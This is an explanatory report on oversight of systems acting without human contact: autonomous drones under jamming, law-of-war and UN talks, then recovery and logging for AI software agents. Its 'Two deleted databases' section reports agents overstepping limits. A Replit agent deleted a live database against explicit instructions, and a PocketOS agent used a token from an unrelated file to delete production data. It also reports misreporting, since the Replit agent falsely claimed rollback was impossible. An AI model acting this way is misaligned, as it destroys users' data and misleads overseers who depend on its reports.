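The other accounts differ from Katola's title, which suggests that the drone picked its victims. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, Russian operators had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, and it failed to clear a building on the way. If so, the civilians died because of a flying error, not because the drone mistook them for a target. A pilot with a working video link might have steered round the building.

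### The American rule on lost communications

The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 explicitly required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, if communications failed, the weapon would not select and engage targets that an authorised person had not already chosen. The 2023 version does not contain this rule.

The closest rule in the Department of Defense's current text requires all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete their engagements within a time, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. A weapon that has lost contact cannot get that input, so it must end the engagement once it reaches a limit.

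However, the directive does not require a weapon to stop just because it loses contact. If a commander authorises a drone to attack radars inside a 5-kilometre square until 3 am, and jamming cuts the link at 2:20, the drone may still attack a radar there at 2:50 but not at 3:05. The limits therefore have to be narrow enough to be safe without supervision.

A drone that starts to choose its own targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode. Three senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Under a similar review in the 2012 version, senior officials could approve exceptions to its lost-communications rule.

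Some supervised weapons are exempt from the review, including those that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or mass attacks by missiles and other equipment. The directive defines a supervised weapon as one designed so that operators can intervene before unacceptable damage occurs, even if the weapon system fails. Its definition of failure includes jamming and degraded communications. A weapon that operators can stop only over a link that the enemy can jam should therefore not qualify for the exemption, though the directive does not state this explicitly.

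The rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the memorandum also requires yearly reviews, the first fixed revision cycle in the directive's history. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the Secretary of Defense about the risks of a rushed revision and asked what would protect American and allied forces if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The deadline fell on 3 September, but the Pentagon's directives website still carries the January 2023 text.

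### Carey's proposal to tie autonomy to a map

Since a pilot may be unable to approve each strike, Carey proposes in an article for the Lieber Institute that human judgment move to two decisions commanders can make before launch. They would choose the weapon's program, which sets the types of target it may attack, the rules it follows and how much it may do alone. They would also decide on a map that divides the battlefield into cells, each with its own limit on autonomy and expiry time.

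On warships with the Aegis air-defence system, the commander already chooses a program, which is a set of rules for the expected threat, and the system applies it without the commander approving every interception. Carey gives several reasons why this is not enough for drones. A warship moves slowly and mostly defends itself, while a swarm of attack drones may need different rules from one block to the next. A single flight may cross a village, a friendly platoon and empty enemy ground, and rules strict enough for the village would lose most of the benefit elsewhere. The commander also could not change the program during the flight if jamming had cut the link.

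The map solves this by travelling with the drone. Each weapon has a certified rating for each program, and each cell sets the rating that a weapon needs to attack there without a person. The drone changes its behaviour when it crosses a line or when a time limit passes. With invented ratings from 1 to 3, a plan might look like this:

| Cell | What the staff expects there | Rating needed to attack alone | Window | What a drone rated 2 may do without a link |
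|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Enemy armour, no civilians | 1 | 2:00–2:30 am | Attack armoured vehicles |
| B | A hospital | 3 | 2:00–2:30 am | Cross without attacking |
| C | A friendly platoon | No weapon may attack alone | None | Cross without attacking |
| A, later | Not reassessed | None valid | Closed at 2:30 am | Cross without attacking |

The proposal allows lower-rated weapons to attack in a sensitive cell under direct human control. Without a link, an operator cannot control the drone directly, so it must hold its fire.

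The plan also needs a rule for attacks already under way. If the final dive takes 14 seconds, permission to start it should end at least 14 seconds before the window closes. If the target drives across a boundary during the dive, the drone has to break off, so the plan must also include a place where it can come down with its warhead.

Carey defends this system mainly because it leaves a record of real decisions, including who set each boundary, when they set it and when it expires. After a bad strike, investigators can ask whether the staff classified the cell correctly and whether the weapon's rating was justified. They can learn more from this record than from a log of approvals that a tired operator gave in seconds.

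Carey presents the idea as an extension of existing practices such as kill boxes, areas that commanders open to air attack for a set time. But a pilot who enters a kill box still has to identify each target. Carey would let a weapon with a high enough rating identify targets itself, which is a much bigger change than adding another type of zone. He also cites declared minefields, although most countries have banned anti-personnel mines because marking an area does not reliably protect the people who later walk into it.

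### Four things that have to be true

The map has to be accurate when staff draw it. Showing that a cell contains tanks is easier than showing that it contains no civilians, who may be in cellars or under trees. If staff mark 200 cells as free of civilians and are right 98% of the time, four of those cells contain civilians. Jamming and air defences obstruct the surveillance flights that would reveal these mistakes, so the map may be least accurate where commanders most want to use it.

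Keeping the map current could also overwhelm the people who approve it. Carey expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells and would welcome AI-drafted maps, provided people still make the final decision. But an officer who had to renew 300 cells every half hour would make 600 decisions an hour, with six seconds for each. That officer would be in the same position as the operators whose hurried approvals Carey criticises. Larger cells or longer windows would reduce the work but make the map less accurate.

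The situation also has to stay the same until the attack. A drone flying 20 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour takes 12 minutes, and if relevant changes happen once an hour on average, the earlier formula gives an 18% chance of at least one during the flight. Keeping the time between launch and attack short helps with slow changes, such as families returning to a village. It helps much less when a soldier raises his hands to surrender, because he becomes protected within a second and no map can show it.

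The drone must also know where it is. Jamming and false satellite signals can deprive it of its position, leaving it to estimate its movement from its own sensors. If its accelerometer has a constant error *b*, the position error after time *t* is

position error = ½*bt*²

With an error of one thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, a drone that wants to be sure it is inside a cell 1 kilometre square has to stay away from the edges by the distances below:

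| Time without a position fix | Position error | Share of the cell it can safely use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 18 metres | 93% |
| 2 minutes | 71 metres | 74% |
| 5 minutes | 441 metres | 1% |

Real drones have other errors, but many can correct their position by comparing the ground below with stored images. This works less well at night, under snow or where shelling has changed the landscape. Carey recognises that navigation drifts and would refuse certification to weapons whose position uncertainty exceeds a cell's tolerance. This rule is workable if the drone also tracks that uncertainty in flight and stops attacking when the uncertainty grows too large. False satellite signals are more dangerous than jamming because the drone may not detect that its position estimate is wrong.

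Finally, the certification has to be honest and relevant to the conditions in which the weapon will be used. A manufacturer wants a high rating, and an army that is short of pilots may want one too. Even 300 honest tests without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of about one in a hundred, and the results apply only to the test conditions. An enemy will change those conditions with decoys, paint and netting. The Department of Defense's directive therefore requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt, and further tests when software changes. The testers should be independent of the manufacturer and the unit that wants the weapon, and the rating should lapse when the enemy changes tactics.

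If each of the four conditions holds in 95% of attacks and they fail independently, all four hold in only 81%. The proposal therefore works best against a warship at sea or a column of tanks in empty country, where the map is simple and the target is hard to mistake, and worst in towns and against people.

### Whether existing law is enough

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a treaty with limits that go beyond existing rules. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering soldiers. The reported Bakhmut test shows this risk, because an order to kill everything in an area makes no exception for a medic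 or a soldier who surrenders.

The ICRC would also limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. Other objects become lawful targets through their location, purpose or use, and can lose that status. For example, a bus that carries troops in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon. A tank remains a military object, so a drone that has lost contact is less likely to act on outdated information about it. This limit would make Carey's map safer, because a mistake about who was in a cell would less often lead to an attack on them, but it would not protect civilians standing near a tank.

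Unpredictability is a separate objection. The ICRC supports a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. Human Rights Watch also wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control or target people. Both organisations consider a person's decision to launch insufficient if that person cannot foresee what the weapon will attack.

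Russia argues that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, while the United States prefers voluntary standards, according to Jurist, a legal news service. American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to control a weapon throughout its flight. According to a 2018 US government paper, the appropriate level can vary with the weapon, the setting and the function. British policy seems less settled. Carey cites an armed forces minister who wanted a human in the loop but also the ability to "take the human out of the loop when required".

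There is a good case for relying on existing law. It already allows artillery shells, which nobody can recall, and many missiles that fly for minutes without contact. The people who fire them are judged by the precautions they took and what they could foresee. Requiring a permanent link to the operator would outlaw familiar weapons and might favour cruder ones.

A shell is fired at a chosen place, but the person who launches a searching drone may not know what it will hit, where or when. The longer the drone searches and the more kinds of target it accepts, the less of the attack that person decides at launch. Existing law can deal with extreme cases because it forbids indiscriminate attacks, but it gives a commander little help in deciding whether to allow a search of 10 minutes or three hours. The most useful new rules would therefore limit the search time, the area and the types of target.

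### What the UN talks have produced

The limits in one UN draft came close to this. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. They work through a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, recorded wording on which the group had provisionally agreed. Several parts bear directly on weapons that lose contact:

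- **Limits.** States should restrict the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks that a weapon can carry out alone. They should confine it to a defined perimeter and to "military objects".
- **Changes to the mission.** The weapon should not be able to alter its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through learning while in use.
- **Deactivation.** People should be able to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" it should be able to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
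- **Investigation.** States must have effective ways to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law of war, and to act on the findings.

The words "and/or" matter because a jammed drone cannot receive a command to switch off. A timer that disables the warhead after 20 minutes needs no link and would satisfy the clause, but it could not stop a mistaken attack in the tenth minute. The draft mostly used "should" for limits and deactivation, but "must" for investigations.

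The July 2026 draft report dropped the limit on targets. The ICRC objected that the draft no longer confined the weapons to objects that are military by nature, and asked the group to restore this limit. The December wording was looser than that, since "military objects" could include things that become military through their use. The July draft kept the ban on weapons with effects that nobody can anticipate and limit, the detailed measures for human judgment and control, and the requirements for realistic testing.

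The experts adopted their final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari calls it a diplomatic breakthrough but finds its definition unclear. The December text described an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology, but the final report replaced that phrase with a reference to parts "operating together". Sari argues that this could cover a much looser network, in which one sensor finds a target, a distant computer checks it and another machine attacks. If so, a state might not know in advance which parts it has to review.

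The final definition also covers weapons "capable of" finding and attacking targets alone. Read literally, that would include a drone with a setting like Terminator Mode even when its pilot normally chooses the targets. But the definition may be narrower in another respect than the December draft, which made clear that a weapon used only to damage objects could still qualify. The final version refers to engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life", so a state could argue that it excludes a drone built to destroy fuel tanks, even though such a drone can kill people, as the one in Zaporizhzhia did.

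Castellanos-Jankiewicz criticises the report for another omission. The report covers human control before and during use, but when jamming cuts a drone off from its operator, the only human decisions left to examine are those made before launch. He also objects that the report assigns no responsibility to the companies that build these weapons.

Governments then met in Geneva in November for the convention's Seventh Review Conference. A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but decisions require consensus, so any country can block them. Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the wording weakened during the final night. At about 2 am on 21 November, the draft included a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected,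 and by 3:30 "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

The experts now have until the end of 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Jurist reports that governments will wait until the instrument is drafted to decide whether it should bind them. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Løvold, who favours a treaty, regards the outcome as a process that Russia or the United States can veto at any stage. The text keeps a binding protocol possible, but these talks are unlikely to produce new rules before 2028. Countries that want rules sooner could negotiate elsewhere, as countries did for anti-personnel mines and cluster bombs, though the largest military powers stayed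 out of both treaties.

### What a commander answers for

Under existing law, a commander who launches an autonomous weapon is responsible for her own decisions about it. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and to choose weapons and tactics that reduce harm to civilians. They must not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and they must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the harm would be excessive or that the target is not military. The Protocol binds Russia and Ukraine but not the United States, which accepts many of the same duties as customary law.

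Jamming can make that last duty impossible, because the commander cannot cancel an attack by a drone that no longer receives commands. She can foresee this before launch, so the less able she will be to cancel the attack, the more she has to check in advance and the tighter the limits on the drone should be.

The law judges her by the information reasonably available at the time, so a bad outcome does not prove that she broke it. For a weapon under Carey's system, investigators might ask the following questions:

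| What went wrong | What investigators would ask about the commander |
|---|---|
| Civilians were already in the cell | Did she use the most recent pictures available? |
| Civilians arrived after launch | Was the time window reasonable for that road at that hour? |
| The drone drifted into another cell | Did she know how far it could drift, and leave a margin? |
| The drone mistook an ambulance for a tank | Did she know, or should she have known, that it had done so in tests? |

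A failure to take precautions can break the law of war without being a war crime, which usually requires proof of what the person knew and intended. The statute of the International Criminal Court, for example, covers someone who intentionally launches an attack knowing it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. Castellanos-Jankiewicz therefore thinks prosecutors are unlikely to charge a commander whose drone kills people in an unforeseeable way while nobody can observe it. He is probably right about accidents, but a commander who knows a drone often attacks civilians and launches it into a town anyway would have a much weaker defence. Armed forces can also punish carelessness that falls short of a war crime.

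Command responsibility, in its strict legal sense, makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A drone is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. The doctrine could apply if an officer deliberately marked an inhabited village as empty so that drones would attack it, and his commander knew but did nothing. If everyone involved made an honest mistake, there is no underlying crime for which the commander could be liable.

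The state is also responsible. If its armed forces violate the law of war, it may owe compensation even if no court convicts anyone. The December draft from the GGE on LAWS stated that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". A government cannot avoid a claim by arguing that its drone was out of contact when it attacked.

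## Making actions recoverable

After a mistaken drone strike, a state can do little more than pay compensation, whereas people can often reverse a software agent's mistake completely. Recoverability matters most for systems that lose contact, because people can repair a mistake only once they know about it.

### Three classes of action

Actions fall into three classes according to what people can do about a mistake. People can undo some actions completely. They can only compensate for others. A refund, for example, returns a customer's money, but she may have missed a rent payment in the meantime. The remaining actions are final, because nobody can reverse them or make up for most of the harm.

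| | People can undo it exactly | People can only compensate | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Moving a private file to another folder | Deleting a report that its author can rewrite from notes | Destroying the only copy of a recording |
| Payments | Scheduling a payment that the bank has not yet sent | Charging a customer twice | Paying a fraudster who has withdrawn the money |
| Messages | Queuing an email that is still in the outbox | Sending customers the wrong opening hours | Sending a false all-clear that leads someone into danger |
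| Disclosures | Creating a public link that nobody has opened | Leaking a password that its owner can change | Revealing a patient's diagnosis |
| Vehicles | Setting a wrong destination before departure | Denting a parked car | Killing a pedestrian |
| Weapons | Launching a drone that returns without attacking | Destroying an empty warehouse | Killing someone |

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for undoing an action exactly. There must be a full record of the earlier state, whoever is responsible must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. Emailing a spreadsheet to the wrong client fails the third condition, even if the sender has copies.

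Waghmare and Sufi of Two Much Labs in Singapore use a finer scale that adds classes for actions that change nothing and actions that are hard to recover from. They rated 536 tools that agents can use, judging each by its broadest effect. Of the 203 that change something, they rated 31 as exactly restorable and 115 as irreversible. These ratings are provisional. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI system's help, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a less recoverable class.

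### How delay changes the class

An action can become harder to undo while nobody is watching. Gmail can hold an outgoing email for up to 30 seconds, and the sender can cancel it in that time without a trace. After the email arrives, the sender can only send a correction, which may be useless once the recipient has acted on the email. A bank can often stop a payment in the first hour or ask for the money back the next day, but there is often nothing it can do once the recipient has emptied the account.

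For a system without supervision, recovery therefore has a deadline:

time out of contact + time to notice + time to restore < time for which recovery remains possible

Suppose an agent deletes a database at 5 pm on Friday, and the hosting company keeps deleted data for 48 hours. The data is permanently lost at 5 pm on Sunday, 16 hours before the staff return at 9 am on Monday. If the agent had deleted the database on a Tuesday, 48 hours would have given the staff plenty of time to restore it.

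Backups expire too. If a company makes a backup every *P* days and keeps each for *K* days, the last good backup may already be almost *P* days old when the mistake happens. Someone must then notice within *K* − *P* days to be sure of finding it. Railway's *Backups*, a guide from an American cloud hosting company, gives three schedules that customers can switch on:

| Backup schedule | Work from before the mistake that may be missing | Time in which someone must notice |
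|---|---|---|
| Daily, kept for 6 days | Up to 1 day | 5 days |
| Weekly, kept for 27 days | Up to 7 days | 20 days |
| Monthly, kept for 89 days | Up to 30 days | 59 days |

If a customer's agent corrupted some records on 1 March and the customer didn't find out until 1 April, they would have to rely on the monthly backup. Restoring all of it would also remove everything people had entered since the mistake.

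Losing contact can immediately make a recoverable action unrecoverable, as when jamming cuts off a drone that its commander could otherwise have recalled. Planners should therefore classify each action by what they could do about it without a link.

### Snapshots and rollback

A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment, and rollback means returning to it. A safe rollback has four steps:

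1. Save the state before the agent acts, and check that the copy is complete.
2. Let the agent act, and record the state it leaves behind.
3. Before restoring anything, compare that state with the current one to find work that others have done since.
4. If nobody has changed anything, restore the snapshot. Otherwise, reverse only the agent's changes, or ask a person if the two sets of changes overlap.

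Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens without the third step. In four small text files, an agent edited one paragraph and someone else later edited another. Restoring the whole snapshot erased the later edit every time. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, removed the agent's edit and kept the later one in all four files. When both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone else had since added to it, although the database then looked exactly as it had at the start.

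The agent's own memory also has to be restored carefully. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that developers can always roll an agent's context back to an earlier point, but can only partly reverse its effects on the outside world. If they restore the memory alone, the agent may pay an invoice again because it has no record of the first payment. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the memory and the working environment together, and keeps notes from the failed attempt so that the agent can try something else. The ACRFence system records irreversible effects so that the agent can account for them when it retries.

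### Compensating transactions

Rollback is impractical for tasks that take hours or involve several organisations. A database normally locks the records that a transaction uses until the transaction ends, so a long one can hold up everybody else. In *Sagas* (1987), the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into short steps, T₁ to Tₙ, each of which finishes and releases its records. Each step that might need reversing has a compensating transaction, C. If the task fails after step *j*, the system runs the compensations in reverse order:

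T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Suppose an agent sells a bicycle by reserving it (T₁), charging the customer (T₂) and booking a courier (T₃). If no courier is available, it refunds the customer (C₂) and then releases the bicycle (C₁). The shop may still have to pay the card fee, and another buyer may have gone elsewhere while the bicycle was reserved. Garcia-Molina and Salem accepted such lasting effects because other people can see and act on each step before the task ends.

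A compensating action, such as a refund, can also fail. If the bank rejects the refund, the software has to try again or call a person. A step that can't be compensated for, such as sending a confidential file, should come after every step that might fail.

### Staging, delays and caps

**Staging** lets people see a change before it takes effect. The agent prepares the change in a separate copy, software shows how it differs from the live version, and someone releases or discards it. The agent must not be able to reach the live version by mistake. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that in July 2026 a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website. The agent ran a tool that starts by wiping a scratch database, but gave it the address of the live one, which erased the data in all 22 tables. Most of the data was recoverable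 from backups and other sources, but the developer had to rebuild part of the site.

With **delayed execution**, a system accepts an order but carries it out later. A "soft" deletion, for example, hides the data at once and destroys it after two days unless someone cancels. This is only useful if cancelling works. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a Railway customer says they reattached a deleted storage volume whose status was "Ready" but could not access the data. The customer had lost only development data. Delay can also do harm when the order was right, since a leaked medical file should disappear immediately.

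**Caps on quantity**, such as the storage agent's overnight budget, limit irreversible harm. A cap must apply to the effects of commands rather than their number, because a limit of ten commands an hour offers no protection when one command can delete a whole database.

### The GoEX proposal

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) combined several of these methods in a proposal for "post-facto validation", in which the agent acts first and a person then accepts the result or undoes it. They reasoned that reading code before it runs is hard, while its results are often easy to check. They compared this to a cake, which is easier to judge by tasting than by reading the recipe.

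GoEX is a program that runs an agent's actions under these rules. For databases, it offers two kinds of undo:

- **Reversal.** A language model writes a second command to cancel the first. GoEX tries the pair on a small imitation of the database and shows the user whether it worked. Other people can keep using the real database, but the undo command may still fail there.
- **Versioning.** The database holds the change as an unfinished transaction until the user commits it or rolls it back. This undo is dependable but makes the database slower, and other users may have to wait.

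For online services, GoEX keeps a table of actions and their reversals. If an action isn't in the table, a language model proposes a reversal, and GoEX records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues describe this as allowing the model to be wrong at most once. Even one error is too many if the first attempt is to reverse a large payment, so they also let developers restrict the agent to reversals that people have approved.

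When an action cannot be undone, GoEX limits the damage by restricting the agent's access. If a user asks it to send a Slack message, the agent gets a key to Slack but not to her bank. The original version chose keys crudely, by looking for the service's name in the request. Deleting a Slack message, which the paper gives as an example of undo, is a doubtful one because people may already have read the message. Patil and colleagues accept that for some work, such as an audit report, checking the process may be better than checking the result. They presented a design and working code but did not measure how often people noticed mistakes in time or how often recovery succeeded.

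### What later systems have measured

Later systems have borrowed from sagas. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM writes its compensating actions while it plans the task, and STRATUS has an undo agent that keeps a list of completed actions and reverses them. *POLAR* objects that people can inspect these recovery paths only after the action. Its own method works out how to reverse an action before it is taken, and blocks the action if it is not reversible enough.

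Measurements of recovery are still scarce. *Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey, examined 435 works on long-running agents and found that only 27 provided any form of rollback. None reported how often recovery succeeded after data was corrupted, or what resources it required. The tests by Waghmare and Sufi have begun to provide such measurements, but they used small files and databases, and no two writers made changes at the same time.

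Undo commands may not restore everything. In tests, the standard command for reversing a saved change in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, worked in ordinary cases but lost the record of an unfinished merge in both tests that included one. Unsaved text from a closed browser tab came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a more elaborate editor came back in none of the three. An organisation therefore has to test recovery with the software and settings it uses.

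### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a company that sells AI programming tools, deleted the live database of an app that the investor Jason Lemkin was building, even though he had told it not to change any code without permission. The database held contact details for more than 1,200 executives. The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that rollback was impossible. Lemkin then wrote in a post, reproduced by LatestLY (2025), that "the rollback did work".

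Accounts agree that Lemkin got the data back but differ on how. Fortune (2025) says that he recovered it manually, while SFist (2025) reports a restoration from backup. The Stack (2025) noted that Replit's guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent and given up, a time limit on recovery could have made the loss permanent. According to Replit's *Data recovery* guide, one Replit plan now offers 7 days of history for live databases. In response to the incident, Replit also separated development databases from live ones.

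The second case began on Friday 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, founder Jer Crane describes how an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a login problem in a test environment. It decided to delete a storage volume, found an access token in an unrelated file and sent one command to Railway, which hosted the data. The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and seemed to have erased the recent backups too.

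Crane restored a three-month-old copy of the data. On Saturday, renters arrived to collect cars, but the firms had no record of their bookings. He helped the firms reconstruct the missing records from payments, calendars and emails. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full. The recovery came too late to prevent the weekend's disruption.

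In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's explanation. A deletion through its website took effect after 48 hours, but one through its programming interface took effect immediately. The command also hid the ordinary backups from the customer. Railway probably recovered the data from the separate copies it keeps at another site in case of disaster. It has since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface and delayed the deletion of backups. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* had warned that two interfaces with similar powers can differ greatly in how far people can reverse mistakes.

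PocketOS may also have been lucky. Eleven days earlier, another customer had deleted the wrong volume with the same command and asked for help in *Postgres volume lost* (2026). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The two cases may have differed technically, but no company should count on an emergency copy that its supplier has not promised to restore.

Ordinary backups also fail. In October 2026 the makers of a Swedish television series lost a finished season. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) attributes the deletion to an agent, but the broadcaster TV4 denies this, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). The programme director blamed a failed backup for the loss, and the editors had to cut the season again from raw footage.

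### What a 99% recovery rate leaves out

Suppose a company's agents make 200 mistaken actions in a month. Staff roll back 190, compensate for 8 and cannot recover from 2. The company could report that it recovered from 198 of 200 mistakes, or 99%. With some invented costs, the result looks different:

| Mistake | Number | Harm without repair | Harm after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| File moved to the wrong folder | 190 | $3,800 | $0 |
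| Customer charged twice | 8 | $4,000 | $800 |
| Customer list sent to an outsider | 2 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | 200 | $107,800 | $100,800 |

Recovery removed only 6.5% of the harm. Perfect compensation for the double charges would save another $800. A reviewer like the one in the earlier example, who stopped 65% of bad requests, would save $65,000 on average if she checked every message that contained customer data.

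The recovery rate also barely changes with the number of costly mistakes. Next month there could easily be none, with total harm under $1,000, or four, with total harm over $200,000, and the rate would still be between 98% and 100%. A company should therefore report final actions separately, with the harm each one caused.

### Whether undo can replace approval

A good argument for being able to undo an agent's actions is that, unlike requiring approval, it lets the agent keep working overnight and takes up a person's time only when something goes wrong.

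A simple comparison shows when this is enough. Let *c* be the share of bad requests that a reviewer would refuse, *d* the chance that someone notices the mistake in time, and *r* the share of the harm that recovery removes. Leaving aside the cost of reviewing and repairing, undo prevents more harm than approval if

*d* × *r* > *c*

With a reviewer who catches 65% and some illustrative figures, the answer depends on the action:

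| Action | Noticed in time (*d*) | Harm removed (*r*) | Harm prevented by undo | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving files to a holding folder | 90% | 95% | 86% | Undo |
| Changing one figure in a large database | 40% | 95% | 38% | Approval |
| Emailing a customer list to an outsider | 95% | 5% | 5% | Approval |

Supporters of undo are most likely to overlook the database example. The change is fully reversible, but nobody may notice it for months. Checking results also takes skill, and programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues missed most of the hidden faults. Until someone notices the mistake, other people build on it. A wrong price leads to orders, invoices and tax returns that stay wrong after the price is corrected.

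When operators rely on undoing an action, other people also bear the harm until it is repaired. The renters who arrived on Saturday had not agreed to that risk, and restoring the database on Monday did not help them. When a car hits someone or a weapon kills, the harm cannot be undone, so the control has to come before the action, through approval or strict limits.

Even where undo works, it may replace few approvals. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of 1,209 harmless agent runs and found that they would have required approval 1,904 times. Saving private files before the agent added to them eliminated only one of those approvals. The recorded tasks contained few such changes, so a programming agent that works in a private copy would benefit far more. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that the existence of an undo command does not justify letting an agent act alone.

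Approval and undo can work together. If a reviewer stops 65% of bad file moves and undo repairs 86% of the harm from the rest, about 5% of the harm remains, assuming the mistakes she misses are no harder than others to notice later. But both PocketOS and Railway found that one command could remove the data and hide its backups. An agent assigned to clear unused files may also see old backups as files to delete. The agent should therefore have no access to the backups, and anyone who wants to delete them or shorten their retention period should need a second person's approval.

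## Keeping records that can be trusted

Staff can restore a deleted file only if they know that an agent deleted it, and when. If nobody was watching, they have to rely on a log, a list of events that software records as they happen. The log needs enough detail to explain a mistake, and it has to be hard to alter because the people who read it after an accident may disagree about who was to blame.

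### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a farm drone loses contact for 40 minutes and sprays a public footpath with pesticide. To work out what went wrong, a reviewer needs nine kinds of information:

| What to record | Question that nobody can answer without it | Entry for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | What information did the system have? | Camera images, wind speed, satellite position |
| Software version | Do other drones have the same fault? | Flight software 4.2, field map of 3 May |
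| Limits in force | Was the system allowed to do this? | Field 7 only, until 11:00, in light wind |
| Decision | What did it choose to do? | Spray the next strip |
| Action | What command did it carry out? | Nozzles opened at 10:22:14 |
| Effect | What happened as a result? | 3 litres released over the path |
| Human commands | Did anyone order it, approve it or try to stop it? | Pilot sent "stop" at 10:22:10 |
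| Link status | Could anyone have seen or stopped it? | No link from 10:05 to 10:45 |
| Clock time | In what order did these things happen? | Drone's clock 2 seconds ahead of the pilot's |

The pilot's "stop" command never reached the drone, so only the ground station could have recorded it. Both ends of a link therefore need a log.

A log should record the agent's decision, the action it took, and the effect of that action. In the case Antipov reported, a log of decisions alone would have shown a routine wipe of a scratch database, not the loss of the live one. Where possible, a separate instrument should record the effect. For example, a flow meter shows how much pesticide left the tank, while the command to open the nozzles shows only what should have happened.

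Engineers can often reproduce a conventional control program's result by rerunning the same software version with the same inputs. This may not work for an AI agent, because language models usually generate text partly at random. The log must therefore include the model's output, instructions, settings and available tools. A company that rents a model should also record the exact version, since the supplier may update the model without changing its name.

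Clocks need checking too, because one that runs fast by 20 parts in a million gains 1.7 seconds a day. The drone's clock was two seconds ahead of the pilot's, so the nozzles opened two seconds after the pilot sent "stop", not four as logged. If the drone's clock had instead been five seconds behind and nobody had noticed, the nozzles would have seemed to open before the pilot sent "stop". The drone and the ground station should compare clocks whenever they have a link, and each should number its entries so that their order is still clear if its clock is wrong.

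### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people to identify risks and substantial changes, and to monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Both must keep them for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.

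Providers and deployers only have to keep the logs they control. An employer whose recruitment software runs on the supplier's computers may have no logs, so the contract should specify who keeps which logs.

Article 12 does not list what most systems must record, but it does for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match and who verified the result. The logs can leave out inputs that produced no match, so a reviewer could investigate false matches but not people the system missed.

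The duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the same law that postponed the override duty in Article 14, left the wording of these three articles alone but changed the dates:

| System | When the logging duties start |
|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under certain EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
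| Machinery, such as factory robots | Under its own rules, due to apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before the start date | Only after a significant change in design |
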